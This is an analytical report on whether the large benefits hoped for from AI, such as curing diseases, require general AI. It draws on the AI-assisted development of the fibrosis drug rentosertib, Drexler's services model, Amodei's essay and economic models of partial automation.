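# Do the transformative benefits of AI require general intelligence?

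## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the usual name for an AI system that could take on most kinds of intellectual task, including unfamiliar ones, without its builders having to remake it for each. Several AI companies aim to build it, and they defend that goal largely by its expected benefits: cures for most diseases, new sources of energy and much faster economic growth. Some researchers and company leaders think these benefits depend on general AI, because so much of research consists of choosing problems, connecting distant fields and handling the unexpected. Others expect specialised AI systems, directed by people, to produce the same benefits, or doubt that a shortage of intelligence is what holds the benefits back.

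Some of the boldest claims about AI concern medicine. Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that curing most human disease in five to ten years may be possible. Specialised AI has already helped develop a treatment most of the way to market, so we can examine who or what did each step.

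### From a disease to a drug

Insilico Medicine, which develops drugs with AI, has brought rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, into the last round of human trials. The disease progressively scars the lungs, and half of untreated patients die within two to three years. The approved drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe the early steps in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. They began with PandaOmics, a program that ranks genes by their promise as drug targets (a target is a molecule in the body whose activity a drug could change). The ranking draws on measurements from patients' tissue, maps of which proteins interact, and the text of papers, trial records and grant applications. The team restricted the search to kinases, a class of enzyme that chemists know how to block,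 and filtered for novelty. TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a target for this disease, ranked first.

A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules that might block TNIK. People guided this step too, by choosing the pocket on the enzyme where the molecule should sit and a chemical bond it had to form there. Chemists synthesized some of the compounds and tested them. The first promising ones bound tightly to TNIK, but they barely dissolved and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of redesign produced rentosertib, which the team tested in cells, mice and rats, and then in 78 healthy volunteers.

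It took about 18 months to go from finding the target to naming a candidate drug. That figure and the estimated cost often cited with it, $150,000, come from the industry itself, and the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution with both. The later steps are slower. In a first trial for efficacy, patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* treats this result as still needing confirmation, and Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, points out that the trial had only 71 patients. Phase 3, the large trial that regulators normally want before approval, began dosing in September 2026. It will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks each and is expected to finish at the end of 2029 (City News Service,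 *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026).

The table sets out the division of labour, filling in from general industry practice where rentosertib has not yet arrived.

| Step | What specialised AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a disease | Helps rank the options | Decide which need is worth years of work |
| Find a target | Ranks genes | Supply the data, set the filters, accept or reject the result |
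| Design a molecule | Generates structures | Choose the binding site and which structures to make |
| Make it and mend its faults | Proposes better versions | Synthesise, measure, decide which fault matters most |
| Test in cells and animals | Helps analyse results | Design and run the experiments |
| Test in patients (phases 1 to 3) | Predicts trial outcomes | Write the trial plan, treat patients, watch for harm |
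| Win approval, monitor after sale | Helps draft filings | Judge whether benefit outweighs risk |

People do the rest, and much of that work doesn't belong to any one row. Someone has to notice that a solubility problem sends the project back to the chemists, or that a result in mice changes the dose for volunteers. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), coordinating specialists is a project manager's job. *Step 3*, a page of the FDA's public guide to drug development, lists the others on the team that reviews a plan for human trials: a medical officer, a statistician, a pharmacologist, a chemist and other specialists. Rentosertib is typical in needing so much human work. In every AI-assisted programme that *Computer-aided drug discovery* surveys, reaching human trials still took extensive medicinal chemistry, pharmacology and experiment.

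### What the words mean

PandaOmics and Chemistry42 are narrow tools, meaning AI systems that are each built for one bounded kind of task, however well they perform it. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is another. The label depends on the task a system is built for, not its components, so PandaOmics is a narrow tool even though it includes language models.

General AI is harder to define. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, count eight notions of generality that machine-learning researchers use, including the variety of tasks a system performs, its success on data unlike its training data, and the variety of goals it can pursue. OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that AGI is a poor goal for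 research, partly because the promise of a general tool lets people put off deciding what they want it for. The definition at the head of this section combines variety of tasks with success on unfamiliar ones, because the argument about benefits depends on those two notions.

On that definition, generality comes in degrees, and today's leading models already have a fair amount of it. The same language model can write software, summarise papers, help with a regulatory filing and work on research mathematics. The online essay *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* compares a system that has a thousand separate skills and no transfer between them with one that has a hundred skills, each of which also works on problems slightly outside those it was built for. The second system is more valuable if each problem it newly solves helps it solve one further out. Otherwise the first system's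 breadth may be more useful, and a large enough collection of narrow tools can also be broad.

A transformative benefit is a gain large enough to change how people live, such as ending a major class of disease or multiplying the rate of economic growth. Rentosertib alone would not qualify, because each year in the United States only about 7 people in 100,000 develop the disease it targets. A drug that stopped fibrosis, or scarring, in every organ might qualify. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate that fibrosis plays a part in up to 45 per cent of deaths in industrialised countries.

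Integration means deciding what to work on, passing results between tasks and fields, and judging what those results mean together. It covers most of the right-hand column of the table and nearly all the work that connects one row to another.

### The argument, premise by premise

The requirement claim is the claim that people cannot have transformative benefits, or cannot have them soon or cheaply enough, without general AI. Written out as an argument, it runs:

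1. The benefit depends on getting a certain set of intellectual tasks done.
2. No narrow tool, and no collection of narrow tools, can do some of those tasks.
3. People cannot do the remaining tasks well enough or fast enough.
4. Therefore the benefit requires general AI.

This report calls the premises the task premise, the tool premise and the people premise. The conclusion also assumes that general AI could do the remaining tasks, though this is rarely stated separately. If it could not, the premises would show only that nobody gets the benefit.

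Six grounds recur in support of the tool and people premises:

- Problem formulation, choosing a question worth answering and stating it so that someone can work on it, has to happen before any narrow tool has a task.
- Recombination, making a new idea by joining existing ones, often draws on fields that rarely meet, while each narrow tool covers one.
- The burden of knowledge, the growing amount a researcher must learn before reaching the frontier of a field, makes it harder for any one person to hold the whole picture.
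- Anomalies, observations that conflict with what current theory or practice leads one to expect, can start a discovery that nobody had set out to make; the FDA, in FDA's *Step 1*, names unanticipated effects of existing treatments among the usual origins of new drugs.
- The long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common, is too long for anyone to build a tool for every case.
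- Weak links, tasks that limit total output however much the other tasks improve, mean that even a small remainder of undone work can hold back the whole, a point that economists have put into models.

The essay on generality uses a thought experiment to show what the tool premise commits its defenders to. Suppose someone had every capability that people hope for from general AI, but in separate narrow models. The essay's author suspects that nothing would be missing, and thinks that most arguments for generality are really arguments for a list of capabilities. A defender of the requirement claim can answer that the separate models would still need something to connect them, which is integration again, and that nobody can write the list in advance, because research keeps producing tasks that no one had listed. The author replies that the second point supports adaptability, which need not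 come with generality. That reply has some force against people who value generality for its own sake, but much less against the requirement claim, because there "general AI" means a system that adapts to most unfamiliar intellectual tasks.

### Impossible, slower or dearer

"Requires" can mean that without general AI the benefit would be impossible, much slower to arrive, or much more expensive.

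If the claim is that a benefit is impossible without general intelligence, one counterexample refutes it for that benefit. A modest test is coming with a psoriasis pill from the Japanese drugmaker Takeda, designed partly with software that combines physical simulation and machine learning. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the FDA's decision in mid-March. Approval would show that people with computational tools can bring a drug to approval, but it would show little about ending a class of disease, where the claim matters most. No number of failures can establish impossibility, because that requires an argument that the benefit can't be achieved in principle without general intelligence.

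If the claim is about speed, it has to compare how fast the benefit arrives with general AI and how fast it arrives without it. Forecasts usually don't give separate figures for the two. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reports that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, thinks that within a decade AI could cut average drug development time from 12 years to about 8. He also hopes it could raise the share of drugs entering trials that win approval from 8 to 12 per cent. His figures don't distinguish general AI from other kinds. Anyone who argues from speed must also say how slow is too slow, which depends on who is waiting. For example, most people with untreated pulmonary fibrosis would not survive a four-year delay.

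Claims about cost should be checked against financial records. A general system might save money by learning once what many narrow systems would each have to learn. The essay on generality expresses doubt about this, arguing that the largest models are very expensive to train and run while specialised ones are much more efficient. In drug development, the price of the AI may hardly matter. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of about $671 million to take a cancer drug through its three phases of trials, including failures and the cost of capital. That figure and the $150,000 for rentosertib's early work measure different things, but the gap is so wide that general AI could greatly reduce the total cost only by making trials cheaper or less likely to fail.

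### Three replies

One reply is that people can do the integrating, which denies the people premise. Its defenders can point to institutions set up to do this. *Cross-sectoral and cross-agency team science* describes a US government centre that takes on promising compounds from universities, charities and companies and brings together the expertise needed to prepare each one for human trials.

Another reply denies the tool premise by arguing that many bounded tools together suffice, a position the engineer Eric Drexler has worked out at length. Having many tools is not enough by itself. Rawat recounts that Vertex, an American drugmaker, had some 50 AI companies comb through its data on 10,000 compounds, and that its executive chairman told the Wall Street Journal that none produced a working drug. This is one executive's summary, and it does not show whether the tools, the data or the compounds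 were at fault.

The remaining reply is that something other than intelligence limits progress, so the task premise leaves out what matters most. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, says that AI has cut its rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule from about eight to three, and each round from eight weeks to four, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*. That is a fivefold speedup, from about 64 weeks to 12, but it saves only about a year in a process that lasts 10 to 15 years. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago who helped count the AI-assisted drugs now in trials, told CNA that he does not expect them to win approval any faster, because human trials and regulators are the bottleneck. If he is right, the argument from speed suffers most, because a trial that has to monitor patients' lungs for 52 weeks takes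 that long whoever designed the drug. The claim of impossibility survives, since general AI could still be necessary without being enough.

It can be hard to tell whether progress is limited by a lack of intelligence or by a lack of something else, such as experimental data. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70 per cent of drugs get through phase 1 trials, which mostly test whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body. About 33 per cent of those get through phase 2, which tests whether hitting the target helps the patient, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder get through phase 3, so only six or seven in a hundred pass all three. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports, from a small sample, that drugs discovered with AI have passed phase 1 at 80 to 90 per cent and phase 2 at about 40 per cent, the latter close to the historical norm. Daphne Koller, founder of the drug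 developer Insitro, argues that AI is designing better molecules, but that most drugs that fail in trials act on their target as intended and the target is the wrong one. The trial figures are consistent with both sides of the debate. Someone who thinks general intelligence is required can argue that choosing the right target takes the integration that narrow tools lack, while a sceptic can argue that for many diseases nobody knows which proteins drive the illness, and that only experiments on patients will tell.

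### Which evidence tests which premise

The tool premise is the easiest to test directly. Researchers can give AI systems a research problem and see where they fail. Laboratories and car companies already use specialised systems and can count how often a person has to intervene. Such results go out of date quickly, because a failure shows only what one system could not do at one date. Experts have also predicted before that certain tasks would need general intelligence, and checking how those predictions turned out can guard against reading too much into a failure. Only a conceptual argument could show that narrow tools will never be able to do a task.

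Statistics on science bear mainly on the people premise. They can show whether researchers take longer to reach the frontier of their field than they used to, and whether work that joins distant fields has more influence. Studies of scientific groups can show how much knowledge a team can combine when no member has all of it. Both kinds of evidence describe people working with the tools of their time, so they don't settle how well people would integrate knowledge if they had much better tools.

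The evidence on the task premise is historical. Case histories of discoveries show which steps mattered and whether anyone could have specified them beforehand, though the famous cases are a biased sample. Some past technologies changed daily life with narrow capabilities, which counts against a blanket claim that this is impossible, but a future benefit may need different tasks. Economic models, unlike these kinds of evidence, take the premises as inputs. A model can show how much one unautomated task would limit growth if it were a weak link, but it takes observation to find out whether any real task is one.

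## Arguments over whether bounded tools can add up to general capability

The idea that a general machine would take over invention goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as they could keep it under control.

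If Good was right, general AI would be enough to produce the benefits. His argument doesn't address the requirement claim, which is that nothing less would be enough. The argument also relies on only one of the machine's many abilities, designing better machines. A system with only that ability would start the same process, and could presumably design whatever specialised machine was needed for a cure.

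### Amodei's virtual biologist

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks and direct experiments through laboratory robots or human staff. Millions of copies would run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei answers biologists who expect little from AI because it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. He thinks they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He wants a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including designing experiments and inventing new methods of measurement.

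His main reason is how he thinks biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they depend mostly on talent. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. And the successful projects were often small ones that nobody had thought promising, which suggests to him that discoveries don't depend mainly on money.

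These observations have other possible explanations. A researcher with one famous discovery finds it easier to get funding and good students for the next. Amodei also says that some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, which may account for part of the CRISPR delay. Even if biology is short of ingenuity, as he argues, it would take a further argument to show that the ingenuity has to come from a general system rather than from people with better tools. He comes closest to making one when he says that AI can truly accelerate biology only by speeding up the whole research process. That is a good objection to a tool that speeds up one stage, but a collection of tools could cover every stage. He allows that his powerful AI might consist of several interacting models, and his proof of principle is AlphaFold, which he calls a narrow tool.

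He acknowledges that cells and animals grow at their own pace, experiments often have to follow one another, good data is scarce, some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict, and laws and customs make progress slower than physics allows. He expects intelligence to help overcome some of these obstacles over time, for example through laboratory models that replace animal experiments. For drugs that work very well, he considers about a year from start to finish realistic, and notes that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months. Overall, he guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

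That guess makes his position a claim about speed. He thinks human biologists would make the same progress without general AI by the end of the century, but that most people now alive would die before many of the cures arrived.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) separates the automation of invention, the key step in Good's argument, from the idea of a generally capable mind. He objects that Good's definition measures intelligence by what an adult can already do, whereas we also call a child intelligent, meaning that the child can learn. People learn and act with the same brain, but in software the two can happen apart. For example, a company can train a translation system on one set of computers and release a finished product that learns nothing more.

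Drexler describes AI in terms of services, meaning tasks performed for a client, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. He argues that the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which general intelligence requires, can also be a service. His proposal, comprehensive AI services, is a growing collection of services that includes the service of making new ones.

Suppose a laboratory needs to count a type of cell that no existing program recognises. One service works out what the laboratory wants and asks which mistakes would matter most. Others design a program, train it on images of the cells, and try to make it fail. The laboratory receives a program that only counts these cells. No single service has to be able to do everything, and the finished program doesn't have to contain the services that built it.

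Drexler's motive is largely safety. He worries about a general agent that keeps rewriting itself, and thinks developers could test a stable product with a bounded job much more thoroughly. He also thinks bounded services would provide everything useful that such an agent could, so he sees no compelling reason to build one.

This is a weaker argument against the claim that the benefits require general intelligence than it first appears. By the definition used here, a collection of AI systems that can produce a tool for most unfamiliar intellectual tasks is itself general AI, even if every tool it produces is narrow. Drexler would agree. He writes that the "C" in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and that people would be inclined to credit a coordinated pool of AI systems with general intelligence if it could do theoretical physics and biomedical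 research. He denies that general capability has to be in a single agent, which leaves open whether the benefits require general capability.

Another question is whether a service that develops new services can exist. Drexler argues that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks step by step, including the tasks in AI research that people still do, so AI research will be automated too. The argument is valid, but he introduces its first premise "by hypothesis", and anyone who doubts that bounded tools can do everything will doubt that premise. He also wrote in 2019 that people still had to define what automated searches for better AI designs would search through, and that fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time. As long as that is true, his services are tools that people direct, and those people supply part of the general capability.

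Some opponents of AGI take a more modest position. They concede that no network of narrow systems would match a superintelligence that kept improving itself, and that building so many separate systems might cost more. They still expect the network, with people in charge, to bring cures for most diseases. Specialised technologies already complement each other in this way. Cars can't fly and airliners are useless for short trips, but together they get people almost anywhere. The concessions do little to weaken the claim that such benefits are possible without a superintelligence, since a network could fall well short of one and still cure cancer, but they matter more if the dispute is about speed or cost. Those who hold this position accept the delay because they expect a superintelligence to be uncontrollable.

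### Soares's dilemma

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the services idea. He argued that either the separate services would fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and be useless for the hard problem they were built to solve, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back all the dangers.

Soares was writing about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and he warned that he might be misstating Drexler's view. But the same dilemma applies to AI's transformative benefits, and the claim that they require general intelligence seems to hold in both cases. If the services lack something essential, a collection of narrow tools isn't enough. If one of the services is generally intelligent, the benefits depend on general AI.

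This argument is partly right, but it moves too fast. A system could pair a planner with an executor. The planner receives a goal and a list of available tools and returns a list of steps, but it can't run the tools. The executor runs the tool named in each step and reports the result, but it can't choose what to do. If the goal is to find a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme and dissolves in water, the planner lists steps to generate candidates, predict how tightly each one binds, discard those that won't dissolve, and order the rest from a chemist. The executor then carries them out. Neither part is generally intelligent or could do this alone, but together they can. So for a familiar kind of problem, splitting the work loses nothing essential.

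Suppose that the molecule helps sick mice, but so does a control molecule that doesn't act on the enzyme. The solvent may be having an effect, a technician may have mixed up two samples, or both molecules may act on some other target that nobody has thought of. No tool on the list is for finding out why a control worked. The dilemma is a serious one here. A planner limited to the usual sequences will stop, or carry on as if nothing had happened. A planner that can generate the possible explanations, work out which experiment would separate them, and do the same for the next surprise in some other field has most of what people mean by general intelligence, even though it still can't run anything.

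Drexler could add a third part that builds a new tool whenever the old ones don't fit. But something has to detect that they don't fit and specify what the new tool should do, which is problem formulation. Several parts of the system can share this work, so Soares is too quick to assume that the general intelligence must end up inside one of them, though it does have to be somewhere in the system or in the people who use it.

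The dispute is partly about the word "bounded", because a system can have a bounded role but unbounded subject matter. Drexler gives the example of translation. A translation system only turns text in one language into text in another, yet he thinks the best one would draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. A planner that may only write plans has a bounded role in the same sense. This limit may matter a great deal for safety, since it gives the system fewer ways to do harm. It matters much less for the claim that transformative benefits require general intelligence, because a system that can plan an investigation of any subject is doing what, according to that claim, only general AI could do.

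### Where the generality sits

Much therefore depends on what coordinates the tools. It could be a fixed procedure, such as a rule that sends a molecule back for redesign whenever its solubility falls below some threshold. Such a rule relies on the judgement of whoever wrote it and covers the situations that person foresaw. Some fixed procedures look more open-ended. A loop that proposes variations, tests them and keeps the improvements can produce designs that nobody expected, and evolution works in roughly this way. But the loop needs a source of variations and a test of what counts as better. People can write that test for a protein that has to bind a given target, but writing one for "find out why the control worked" is most of the problem.

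If people coordinate the tools, they supply the generality and the system needs no general AI. Studies of groups of specialists can test how well they do this. Drexler often compares such systems to human organisations, where complex services come from coordinating simpler ones. The comparison shows that division of labour works, but not that narrow parts are enough, because every employee of a company is generally intelligent. When two departments misunderstand each other, someone in one of them can usually notice and contact the other.

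The remaining possibility, now common, is that a model coordinates the tools. Developers give a language model access to search engines, databases and specialised scientific programs, and the model selects which to use. If it can do this for most unfamiliar problems, it is general AI, no matter how much of the detailed work other programs do. A model that can do it only for the kinds of problem its developers prepared it for is closer to the fixed procedure.

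### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out in early 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He expected that services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design would, or easily could, come from substantially separate systems. Many readers pictured developers training a new model from scratch for each job.

Companies instead train a few very large models on broad collections of text and other data, then adapt them to particular jobs at a small fraction of the original cost. Critics consider this the report's major omission. If one model can learn most of what thousands of jobs have in common, general capability comes early and the specialised services are built from it, whereas on the services picture general capability would have arrived late, as the sum of many separate achievements.

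Drexler grants that language models show how a single system can hold many abilities. He thinks this weakens, but doesn't defeat, his earlier argument that an all-round system would be needlessly complicated to build. People still adapt these models to bounded jobs through further training and instructions, and in his view general ability makes specialised services easier to produce. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay in his current series, describes AI as a resource and says that systems with many components have become dominant. The sympathetic guide *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls his rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his thought. That rejection helps explain why he looks at what a collection of systems can do together and sees no need to find a mind in it.

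This reasonably describes how many people now build AI applications, but it gives little support to anyone hoping to do without general AI, because the components are often adapted versions, or even copies, of the same few broad models. In *AI Prospects*, the series that includes that essay, Drexler summarises a June 2025 piece by saying that in the new ecosystem "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role", which, if true, means that something in the ecosystem still has to be a generalist.

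### Subtracting generality

The thought experiment in the essay on generality puts each capability in a separate model to see what is missing without generality. Amodei's virtual biologist would become separate models for reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, running the robots, interpreting results, inventing methods of measurement and deciding what to do next.

Whether the list is missing anything depends on that final item. If one model on the list can decide what to do next in any project, the list already includes a general capability, and nothing is missing. If every item has to be narrow, nothing on the list can take on a kind of project that its makers didn't foresee. So the test can't by itself refute the claim that AI's transformative benefits require general intelligence. It does require defenders of that claim to name a more specific ability that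 would be lost than "general intelligence".

A better answer is transfer, the ability to use what one has learned from some problems on problems of a different kind. Without transfer, a collection of tools can't solve a problem that none of them was built for. For example, CRISPR gene editing came from connecting research on bacterial immunity with gene editing. A separate tool for each field could have been excellent at its job without making that connection. Nobody could build a tool for every possible connection either, since 100 fields form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. One tool that looked for useful connections between any fields would solve the problem, but its subject matter would be unlimited, like the planner's.

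This answer is strong against a collection of tools that works without people, but weaker against one that people use, because people can transfer knowledge too, and people made the CRISPR connection. A defender of the requirement claim is left with Amodei's complaint that it took them 25 years.

The other good answer is the cost of building each tool. Suppose that a narrow tool costs *c* to build, that a general model costs *G* to build once, and that adapting the general model to a new task costs *a*. Then *n* tasks cost *nc* with separate tools and *G* + *na* with the general model. If *a* is less than *c*, the general model is cheaper once

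*n* > *G* / (*c* − *a*).

If, to use invented figures, the general model cost $10 billion, each adaptation $10 million and each separate tool $100 million, the general model would become cheaper at the 112th task. The formula leaves out running costs, which usually favour small specialised models, so the true break-even point could be much later. A general model could also help produce small, cheap tools for common tasks. Those tools would then handle most tasks, but their low price would depend on general AI.

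Cost matters most for tasks that come up rarely. It may be worth $100 million to build a tool that thousands of laboratories will use every day. Nobody will spend that on a question that one laboratory asks once, so the question has to go to a person or to a system that can answer it without being rebuilt. Drexler would reply that automated development will make new tools very cheap. That may well be true, but a service that can quickly and cheaply produce a tool for almost any question has the general capability that the tools were supposed to make unnecessary.

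### What argument cannot settle

If someone can list every intellectual task that a benefit depends on, and a narrow tool exists for each, the benefit doesn't require general AI. If a benefit requires AI systems to do open-ended research with no people involved, those systems together amount to general AI, whether they consist of one model or ten thousand. The serious disagreement is about the cases in between, where narrow tools do the work that people can specify and people do the rest.

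In those cases the answer depends on how often a project runs into unexpected problems, how long people take to deal with them, and whether the cost of building narrow tools is falling faster than the cost of adapting and running general models. A drug project that meets a surprise a few times a year can leave it to its scientists with little loss. If surprises come up every day, the scientists may limit the pace of the whole project, however good their tools are. The definition of intelligence does not settle which of these descriptions fits the search for a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

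## Economic models of automating only some tasks

Even with excellent tools, the work scientists still do themselves could slow a project. How much it would do so depends on its share of the total work and on how the parts of the work combine. Economists studied this problem long before AI, because every machine so far has taken over some tasks and left others to people. Given values for a few parameters, their models show how much the remaining tasks can limit total output.

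### Two older ideas

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did in Haydn's day. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they used to, and their wages have risen with their output. Orchestras have to raise pay too, or their musicians will leave for other work, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend less of their income on them and more on concerts, schooling and nursing. Activities that improve slowly therefore make up a growing share of the economy, which slows overall growth.

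Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, multiplies the qualities of the tasks that go into a product. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe. If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 90 per cent of the time, the product works about 35 per cent of the time. Perfecting nine of the steps raises that to 90 per cent, and only work on the tenth can raise it further. Perfecting the tenth step is also worth more once the other nine are perfect, because it adds ten percentage points instead of about four.

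### The task model

Models of automation usually combine tasks with this formula:

*Y* = (Σ *a*ᵢ *Y*ᵢ^((*s*−1)/*s*))^(*s*/(*s*−1))

*Y* is total output and *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done. The weights *a*ᵢ measure how important each task is, and they add up to one. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If *s* is below one, every task is essential, and a finite amount of any one task keeps total output finite even if the amounts of all the others are infinite. As *s* approaches zero, the scarcest task alone determines total output.

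At *s* = 0.5 both exponents become −1, and the formula reduces to

*Y* = 1 / (Σ *a*ᵢ/*Y*ᵢ)

Take a research group with ten equally important tasks and one researcher on each. Every weight is 0.1, and if each task starts at one unit, total output is also one. New tools then make nine of the tasks 100 times more productive, while the tenth, say working out what the results mean, stays as it was. Output becomes

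1 / (9 × 0.1/100 + 0.1/1) = 1/0.109 ≈ 9.2

The tenth task accounts for 0.1 of that 0.109, so further improving the tools for the other nine would add little. Even infinitely productive tools would raise output only to 10.

This assumes that the nine other researchers stay where they are. If the tools run without them, they can all join the tenth researcher. If they do the tenth task equally well, the group produces ten units of it, and output is 1/(0.009 + 0.01), or about 53. Better tools could raise that to at most 100. If the tools still need people to run them, output peaks at about 28, when the group spends slightly more than half its time on the tenth task.

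Moving workers to the last task helps when they have the skill and the task can be split into parts that people can do at the same time. Ten pathologists can read a stack of tissue slides ten times as fast as one. Adding workers doesn't help when each step depends on the one before, or when the task takes a fixed time. A 52-week lung trial still takes 52 weeks with ten times as many doctors. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the same concern about AI research done by AI.

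Serial work limits the speed of one project more than the number of projects that can run at once. The nine freed researchers could each run a trial of a different drug, and with enough patients and money the group would finish ten trials in a year instead of one. That helps a great deal in a field with many independent ideas to test, but much less where each trial has to build on the result of the last.

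### Freed time and unbroken chains

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies the same shift within a single job. As in Kremer's model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. A narrow tool can therefore improve work that it can't do itself. The remaining tasks become more valuable, and the worker's income can rise. Radiologists may be an example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more of them, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones's slides for a talk there in May 2026.

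This supports the reply that people can do the integrating, at least up to a point. Once people spend all their time on the bottleneck task, automating other tasks doesn't free up any more labor.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that it can make sense to automate several tasks together even when automating them one at a time would not. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. It treats work as a sequence of required steps. A person has to check the AI's output only at the end of each unbroken run of AI steps, called a chain. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, the data scientist checks only the report. Giving the analysis to a person would break the chain and add another check, so the firm may leave it to the AI even if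 a person would do that step better.

A simplified calculation shows how much this depends on reliability. Suppose a chain has five steps, each check takes an hour, and the AI has to redo whatever a failed check covered. If the AI gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, checking every step takes about 5.3 hours on average, while checking only the end result takes 1.3. If it gets each step right half the time, checking every step takes 10 hours and checking only the end result takes 32. The two methods break even at about 67 per cent. Improvements that stay below that point don't change how the job is organised, but an improvement that crosses it can change the whole job at once.

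To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI could do with Anthropic's data on which tasks people give it. They took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners, and also asked a language model to order the tasks of many occupations. In both the documented and the generated sequences, AI did consecutive steps far more often than chance would produce. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. When the share of steps suitable for AI was the same, AI did fewer of them where they were scattered. These are correlations, and neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways that the ratings miss.

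If the model is right, a tool that performs one step very well may save little when people still have to do the steps before and after it. This favours a system that can do many steps, but several narrow programs that pass results to one another could also cover the sequence. Because the benefit comes from covering adjacent steps, it doesn't require a system that can take on unfamiliar ones.

### From tasks to economic growth

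Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task model to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines take over a rising share of the tasks in producing both goods and ideas. They concluded that bottlenecks may restrain growth, but that fully automating both kinds of production with AI could make growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

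Benjamin Jones returned to the subject in a 2025 paper on AI in research and development. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises his argument as Baumol's cost disease in research, where the steps that are hard to improve limit what AI can add to the production of ideas. Drug trials are one such step.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how strong such effects have been. They warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change.

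They first asked what would have happened if no further tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950, while machines kept improving at their historical rate at the tasks they already did. Growth in total factor productivity (output growth minus the contribution of additional labour and capital) in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87 per cent lower. The reason is close to Baumol's. As machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap and their share of income shrinks, so further improvement adds very little. In the scenario, the machines' share falls almost to zero, whereas in reality it was 42 per cent in 2023.

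The figure of 87 per cent is fragile. It relies on OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches for sources and writes reports, to list tasks and judge which were automated in each decade. The resulting share of automated tasks in private business rises from a third in 1950 to about four-fifths in 2023. If automation actually went at half the measured rate, the machines' estimated advantage over people in yearly improvement falls from at least 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The results have also changed between versions. A summary of the authors' February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's share of past growth at around half. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) gave the machines' advantage as at least five percentage points a year, compared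 with at least three across all sectors in the March version.

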